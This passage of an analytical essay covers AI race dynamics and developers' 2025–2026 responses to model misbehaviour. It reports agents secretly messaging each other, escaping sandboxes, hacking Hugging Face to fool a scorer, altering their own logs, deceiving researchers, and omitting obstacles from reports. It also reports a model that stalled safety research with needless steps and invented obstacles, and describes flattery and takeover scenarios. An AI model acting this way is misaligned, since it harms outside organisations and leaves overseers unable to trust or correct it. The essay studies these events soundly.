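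In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. Real companies can slow down, watch their rivals, and speed up again if a rival doesn't slow down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

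If disaster strikes at a constant rate $\lambda$ whenever capability is ahead of safety, and firms discount future profits at rate $r$, then the value of racing forever and the value of keeping pace with safety are

$$\frac{1}{r - (\alpha - \beta) + \lambda} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)}.$$

With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $\alpha - \beta$ of 4 per cent, and safety knowledge that advances at half the firms' top speed, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety once the risk of disaster exceeds 2 per cent a year. But they won't necessarily do so. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk, while at high risk pacing is stable and racing is not. At intermediate risk both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

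Secrecy has the opposite effect here from its effect in the 2013 model. If a firm can hide new capabilities until release, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a firm that stops can't restart, it can be rational for both firms to race until disaster is certain if they are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. But a firm that will learn quickly when its rival stops can wait for the rival to stop first, and at moderate levels of trust this can break an agreement that would otherwise have held.

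Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

A company might hurry even without rivals, because it wants its profits sooner or because other people would bear most of the damage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives. In the paper's model, three AI companies progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If they follow a common rule that serves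 their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The figures therefore say nothing about how dangerous AI really is. They are more useful for comparing motives. Impatience, together with the fact that each company bears only part of the hazard it creates, accounts for less than a tenth of the pressure needed to make companies race that fast. The contest for first place has to supply the rest. Measured by the chance of catastrophe, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. (Both figures average over the order in which one removes the two causes.)

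Gan finds that when only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than a rule for everyone would bring. Requiring every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54 per cent if the race continues. Immediate publication of all companies' findings would do more, because nobody could get ahead and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes, however, that real releases are late and incomplete.

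Few experiments have tested how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but added to the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

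The experiment did not confirm the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players took about as many risks at 60 per cent as at 90, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Exploratory analysis found that a player whose opponent had just chosen unsafe development had nearly double the odds of choosing it next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this pattern was less consistent. These exploratory findings need to be tested again, and the setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everybody. Still, the findings suggest that carelessness can spread between rivals even when the penalty for it is severe.

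### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a competition that, unlike the race model, has no finish line or winner. In its scenario, software companies release an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it negotiate faster and get more done, and the others fall behind. Before long, mostly automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade mainly with each other, and this "production web" no longer needs anything from outside. Software and robots replace the remaining staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

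Each company in the web does whatever its software learned to do when developers tuned it for productive business practices, which roughly means maximizing production. Goods become extremely cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

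Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose their importance. Critch stresses that every version ends the same way. The stories describe what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever firm or government performs each step.

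He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing where the group goes. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it. Likewise, if one careful company slows down to repair its systems, customers and investors move to a faster one. Removing the advantage of being careless therefore matters more than having more careful companies.

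### Would a company that serves its owners let this happen?

In a long exchange under the post, Paul Christiano questioned Critch's claim that this failure of cooperation could happen even if each AI system did roughly what its owner wanted. He argued that companies that served their shareholders would automate, trade and grow just as fast, but would then hand the proceeds to those shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, the companies would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity. He also asked why an automated chief executive that saw disaster coming wouldn't explain this to the board.

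He also thought that competition was too weak to force such an outcome, because looking after people costs very little. Imagine that most of the economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the share that remains is

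$$10{,}000^{\,0.95/0.99 \,-\, 1} \approx 0.69,$$

so the loss is nearer a third. Either way, a group that paid for human welfare throughout an enormous boom would still be rich at the end of it.

Critch argued that boards would stop meeting with their automated chief executives. At first the chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to go ahead without them. No director needs to be reckless or deceived for this to happen. The chief executive may even warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but none can arrange it.

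Christiano considers such a system simply misaligned. If it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want, or won't return their property when asked, it has the fault that alignment research is meant to fix. Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. Another participant pointed to a more practical difference, which is how much work it takes to check on a system. If a small team can find out in a couple of days whether the system is still on course, a board that skips the check has mainly failed to resist competition. If the check takes a large part of the effort that went into building the system, the main problem is technical.

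Christiano is right that competition alone is not enough. Honest systems would survive in the market if honesty were cheap, and Critch never gave a convincing example of how ruthless parts of rival economies would cooperate better with each other than their human owners could. But Christiano's figure of a few per cent measures what people consume. Critch was worried about the delay while people decide what they want and check that they are getting it, and in a fast market a week's delay could cost far more than 4 per cent of income. Critch's reply therefore explains why owners might knowingly accept systems that aren't good enough, but not why the systems stay that way, which would require a technical problem that nobody has solved cheaply.

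### Whether small faults add up

Critch objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, he pointed out, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near it:

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}.$$

This is a correct warning against rounding up, but as a description of how companies would drift, it assumes that every decision removes the same small fraction of the remaining alignment and that nobody ever restores any. Many errors don't compound like that. A company that makes a million separate decisions and gets 0.01 per cent of them wrong has made 100 mistakes without losing its purpose.

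Repair changes the result completely. Let $a$ be the degree of alignment, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each step loses 0.01 per cent of it while people repair a fraction $c$ of the shortfall:

$$a_{\text{next}} = 0.9999\,a + c\,(1 - a).$$

Alignment then settles at $c/(c + 0.0001)$. If people repair 1 per cent of the shortfall at each step, it stays at about 99 per cent however many steps there are. If they repair only 0.01 per cent, it settles at one half. If they repair nothing, it declines to zero, as in Critch's calculation. So the argument depends on $c$, a rough measure of the same check-ins that boards give up under pressure. Compounding alone isn't enough to show that small faults become catastrophic, but an industry that stops checking risks the decline to zero.

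The losses are also unlikely to be independent of each other. If many companies use the same few models, they share the same flaws, although one discovery could then repair the flaws for all of them. Competition can also push every company's errors in the same direction, because companies gain from faults that speed up production and lose from those that slow it down. Errors that would otherwise partly cancel out then accumulate. Proxy gaming is this kind of error because, by definition, it raises the number that people reward.

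### Two failures, and how long they must last

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, compared Critch's story with Christiano's and found them much alike. He thinks each requires both a technical failure and a coordination failure, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Boards and governments would learn of the danger in time if AI systems were honest and obedient, and good coordination would let them wait until such systems existed. However, the two failures are linked, because companies in a race have less time for the research that would make honest systems cheap.

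Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 race model, argued in the same exchange that coordination does not have to be very good. A handful of governments control most of the world's economy and have legal power over the companies in it. They have regulated firms and invaded countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He thought they would probably stop the race if their AI advisers truthfully told them it would kill them. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that competition between two or more cultures this century would erode their control over technology until humanity died out.

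One reader noted that the slow versions of these stories, such as the production web, require people to keep failing to coordinate for years as the reasons to act accumulate, whereas a sudden takeover requires them to fail only once. If there were a 20 per cent chance each year that the main competitors agreed on effective limits, the chance that they still had none after ten years would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. The reader could find no exact historical precedent for folly lasting this long, though the response to COVID and the years before the Second World War came close.

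This is a good point for the gradualist side, but the calculation has the same weakness as Critch's, because the years aren't independent. A government that has tolerated something for five years has usually built budgets, careers and expectations around it, and has five years of apparent proof that nothing terrible happens.

### The Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had known for years that the rings were getting damaged. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had partly eaten one away, although the design allowed for no erosion.

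The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that followed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected managers to have broken them to keep to their schedule. But people's idea of acceptable damage had changed. When a damaged ring turned up, engineers treated it as a warning and investigated. They worked out a cause, estimated how much erosion a ring could survive, and noted that a second ring sat behind the first. They then classified the damage as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. The next time, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

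Every successful flight seemed to confirm the judgment. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, objected to this reasoning. When a ring had eroded a third of the way through, officials had called the remaining two thirds a safety margin. Feynman answered that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. In 1985, one ring failed to seal and the ring behind it eroded too. NASA formally restricted further launches, but the responsible manager regularly waived the restriction.

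On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's own managers overruled them. The engineers' chart supported their case poorly because it left out the flights without damage. The inquiry later included those flights and found a pattern that people had missed, though they had seen each instance of damage. Only 4 of the 21 launches at 16 degrees Celsius or above had O-ring damage, but every colder launch did.

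NASA had promised frequent, cheap flights and was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite business. That was enough pressure for it to accept the risk, even though no rival was about to overtake it that week. The case is a stronger warning than the race model in one respect, because Armstrong's teams know exactly what risk they are taking, while the people at NASA sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. A developer that sees its models cheat on tests release after release, without serious harm, could likewise come to regard some cheating as normal.

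### Competition in the air

Airlines and aircraft makers also compete hard, and flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. Competition increased over the same period, particularly after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Critch himself points to research showing that races to the top on safety have happened and that competition works differently across industries.

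| | Shuttle boosters | Commercial aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop flights | Managers who also had to keep to the launch schedule | Regulators who sell neither tickets nor aircraft |
| Who paid for stopping | The programme that stopped | Every operator of the aircraft type, under the same order |
| What people had to prove | In practice, that the launch was unsafe | That the aircraft is safe, before anyone may sell it |
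| How people learned of faults | Specialists inspected parts after each flight | Crashes made headlines, and independent investigators published the causes |

Common rules remove the advantage that drives the race model. An airline that replaces a faulty part loses nothing to its rivals if they all have to replace it. Airlines also share information about near-accidents. In the United States, pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, with some protection from penalties, so the industry learns about many faults before anyone dies. A crash also hurts the company responsible, since passengers can choose another airline and courts can award damages.

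Boeing's 737 MAX shows what happens when these conditions weaken. Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model, and the American regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. In October 2018, a flight-control program that relied on a single sensor pushed a plane into the sea. The regulator soon estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 such crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second crash followed in March 2019, bringing the total killed to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, which stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

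Even then the correction worked because nobody could mistake the crashes for success and the world could manage without one model of aircraft. An aeroplane, like a car, can't learn to hide its faults as an AI system might. Aviation regulators also have authority over everyone who wants to use their airspace, whereas no authority has comparable power over AI developers in rival states. And aviation became safe partly by learning from thousands of fatal accidents, which was possible because the rest of the industry, and everybody else, survived each one.

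## What did AI developers do when they saw gaming in 2025 and 2026?

Competition gives AI companies a motive to tolerate faults they know about, but only their conduct can show how often they do so. Since 2025 they have published a good deal about their own failures, sometimes including the day an employee first noticed a problem. Outsiders can therefore check how long a company waited, what it gave up, and whether it fixed the cause or only the symptom, in which case the fault will tend to come back.

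### A model that flattered its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday and watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

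This was a clear case of proxy gaming. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also included several other changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

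OpenAI rolled back the new version of GPT-4o quickly, three days after its full release, but the first signs of trouble came before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, however, and a small number of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks didn't include a test for it. It trusted the good results over the testers' unease, which it now calls the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped to cause the flattery in training, and OpenAI then used that approval again as evidence that the model was ready. A check that relies on the same proxy as the training will tend to miss whatever the training got wrong.

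The correction was easy because the old version still worked and nobody yet depended on the new one. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy, though people can be satisfied with a flatterer for years. OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. That promise came closer to addressing the cause, and about sixteen months later OpenAI had to decide whether to keep it.

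### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. To measure their full ability, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may have had no solution. The AI agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

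Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A few declined and wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined quickly.

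The agents had little need for an answer key, because many had already worked out the correct answers from public code. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents found their answers, so the break-in could not have raised any agent's score.

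OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also names cheating on the test as a main cause of the incident. The agents were therefore gaming a proxy, and they breached their scope along the way through the intrusion. Impossible tasks played a large part, which fits the experiments on difficulty in earlier sections. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

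OpenAI's published chronology shows how much its staff had seen beforehand:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI's security team starts to investigate |
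| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it begins stopping the runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

A team first saw the messages in May, but about eight weeks passed before anyone responded to the behaviour itself. The leaders who handled the July crash were not on that team and didn't know about the message board. They treated the crash as a security issue, closed one route the agents had used and removed some exposed passwords. Rebuilding the service also happened to erase the messages. None of this fixed the underlying cause, and the problem returned as soon as the tests resumed.

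The gaming had also grown gradually. OpenAI later found in its records that complicated forms of cheating had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. The evidence had been in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found it only with a monitor it had improved after the incident. OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning of many models in training, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

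Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Responding to some of them would not have required difficult research. OpenAI could have extended a monitor it already owned, or told one group of employees what another had seen. Organisations can learn to do both, which is somewhat reassuring for defenders of the gradualist argument. But the third claim still failed for about two months at one of the best-resourced AI companies, even though somebody had seen the problem and no rival needed to be persuaded.

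The investigators also found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied had shown a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, which makes future corrections harder. About 7 per cent of the records contained alterations, all of them small. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people, but people use the same records to find out what happened.

### What the first pause changed

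OpenAI's response cost it much more than withdrawing GPT-4o. It quarantined the main model and stopped research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let each kind of work resume once it met new security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

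Smaller training runs and tests continued during OpenAI's pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month.

Most of the changes were to security and monitoring. They limit what a model can reach and how long it can misbehave before someone notices, but they don't make it less inclined to cheat. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

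It therefore changed the training too. More of its automated graders now judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and they reward a model for pointing out that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. This addresses a cause of gaming, because an agent that gets no reward for giving up on an impossible task has a reason to take any chance of fooling the scorer. But the new graders are also proxies. A model could learn to call a task impossible when it is only hard, and a grader that judges methods can assess only the methods that appear in the records.

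### The September incident and the second pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was looking for information about a blog post's author and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. When that failed too, it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The search for an answer key was proxy gaming. Consulting the chatbot was more clearly a breach of scope than gaming, since a person with internet access might reasonably have done the same.

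Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes this time, whereas OpenAI had taken weeks to understand the summer's events. But the automatic shutdown failed, staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under a limit OpenAI had set in August for its most severe alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they had not shown within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

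OpenAI then abandoned the model, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour", as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes it. In most cases of reward hacking, developers find a fault in the score and fix it, but here the score was right, at least on this point, and the model still misbehaved. The penalties may have been failing to remove the tendency. They may also have needed more time, since training was still in progress and reinforcement learning can only penalize a behaviour after a model has tried it. OpenAI gave up the training it had already paid for without waiting to find out which was true.

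It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted eleven days, until 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce that it had ended until 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

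Outside evidence on that point is mixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research disclosed in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That number comes from a review of past activity, so it partly reflects a more thorough search and doesn't show that the problem grew after the pauses.

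### A model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 and was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. At the end of September, news came out that OpenAI had cancelled it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done.

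The first of these faults, a breach of scope, may have nothing to do with gaming a score. The second often comes from gaming, because a work report that omits failures looks better to whoever is grading it.

This is the best evidence in the record for the gradualist argument. OpenAI had kept its promise of May 2025. It gave up a planned product while competing closely with Anthropic, even though this model had not attacked any outside company and no customer had complained about it.

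The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested.

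OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the version customers already had, and not with the cancelled GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1. Gray Swan's tracker also gives GPT-6.2 a very low rate of cheating. But poor reporting on its own work was one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 was worse than Astra in this respect. OpenAI published that result and released the model.

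On 20 August, before GPT-6 Astra's release, some OpenAI staff complained that the model was making poor progress on safety research. It called for unnecessary preparations, dropped approaches that worked and reported technical obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI then built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, one described as AI safety research and the other as AI capabilities research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the model met 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16 per cent on the capabilities versions. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no difference between the two.

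The gap had grown from nearly nothing to six percentage points during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that in some tests, one of its automated graders had preferred a model that quietly did less over one that openly refused or did the whole job. If that grader caused the fault, this was proxy gaming, but OpenAI could not establish that it did. OpenAI found no sign of deliberate obstruction and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. It published these results on 4 November, eleven weeks after the first complaints and about two months after the release. At that point it was still developing tests and monitors for the problem.

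### Anthropic's pauses and its weaker pledge

Anthropic also had incidents. At the end of July 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The models went beyond the scope of the tests, but there is less reason than in OpenAI's case to think they did so to game a score. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth break-in, which may have happened before the earlier disclosures.

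Pausing training environments can address a cause of gaming, because models learn in training which shortcuts are rewarded. But the pause was far narrower than stopping the development of stronger models, which Anthropic had once promised to do if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have before it builds more capable systems. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

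The race model in the previous section would predict this change. A company without a large lead is in the race that makes careful development hardest, so the revised promise is weakest when people would most want it to hold.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a different proposal in his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry had to pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety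 and security concerns.

The two companies promised unconditionally only the step that would slow them down the least. Outside evaluators could still make a difference, particularly if they learned of something like the May messages before a company's leaders did. To take the steps that would slow development, each company needs the others, and probably a government, to act as well.

The American government declined to impose binding rules. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it. That day, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. AI companies still have no equivalent of the aviation regulators, whose orders bind every competitor at once.

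### Did they correct only the scandals?

A sceptic could say that developers correct gaming when it embarrasses them and is easy to fix, and tolerate the rest. The GPT-4o episode fits this view, since ordinary users could see the flattery. The "wiki incident" fits it too. OpenAI's agents had left messages on outside websites, including about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about this for weeks. Researchers published the story on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

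If scandal were the whole explanation, OpenAI would have done nothing about faults that only its own staff could see. Its record on those is mixed:

| Fault that only OpenAI could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents, late May | Nothing effective until after the break-in |
| GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, August | Investigated, but released the model |
| The agent that reached an outside chatbot, September | Abandoned the model and paused other training |
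| GPT-6.1 Astra's disregard for its instructions, September | Cancelled the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's incomplete reports, November | Published the finding and released the model |

The two strong responses are hard to reconcile with the cynical view. But both came after July, when OpenAI had just been through a public disaster and journalists, investigators and politicians were watching it closely. NASA also investigated its damaged O-rings seriously at first, so these responses might be evidence of lasting reform or only of a few unusually careful months.

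The faults OpenAI tolerated were mild. A model that leaves an obstacle out of its report doesn't attack anybody, and most customers will never know. Software companies routinely sell programs with known defects, and it would be absurd to withdraw every product with a fault this small. But Christiano's stories depend on this kind of fault, which makes results look slightly better than they are and gives nobody a reason to stop. Judging by the record, developers seem much better at correcting gaming that breaks something than gaming that makes results look better.

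Nobody yet knows what developers would do if a correction set them back seriously. One pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and about seven weeks passed between cancelling one Astra model and releasing the next. OpenAI was still one of the two leading companies afterward. None of the cases required a developer to let a rival overtake it.

The public record is also biased, because it omits faults that nobody found or that companies kept private. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The inquiry at OpenAI was a start, but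 it covered mainly one week in July and excluded the company's planned repairs. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

AI developers may soon face a more expensive decision about whether to hold back their most powerful models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Two days later, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relayed an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees described unreleased models that were better than any public system at mathematics, science and AI research, and harder to control in internal tests.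 The companies were debating whether to keep such models in-house or to stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic had delayed one stage of training to strengthen security, but neither company had announced a general halt.

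## Can AI assistance keep correction ahead of the problem?

Correction falls behind in Christiano's stories because human understanding grows slowly while the automated economy grows fast. The most serious technical reply is that AI can speed up understanding too. People whose AI systems mostly follow instructions could use them to find faults, design better training and explain evidence that nobody could get through alone. Correction would then speed up along with everything else.

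### Partly aligned systems as repairers

In the discussion under Christiano's 2019 post, Carl Shulman wrote that he thought the middle of the story, where AI systems serve people fairly well but also mislead them, was unstable. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would together reverse most of the damage, such as the manipulation that results when Facebook maximizes clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

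Suppose AI systems with 10 serious faults can help engineers build successors with 5, but systems with 40 faults do such poor research that their successors have 50. The world would then move quickly toward AI systems with either few faults or many. Shulman allowed for a mixed ending if several powers were closely matched, for example if AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own systems. His argument is reassuring only if people start below the threshold at which successors get worse, and he didn't claim to know where it lies.

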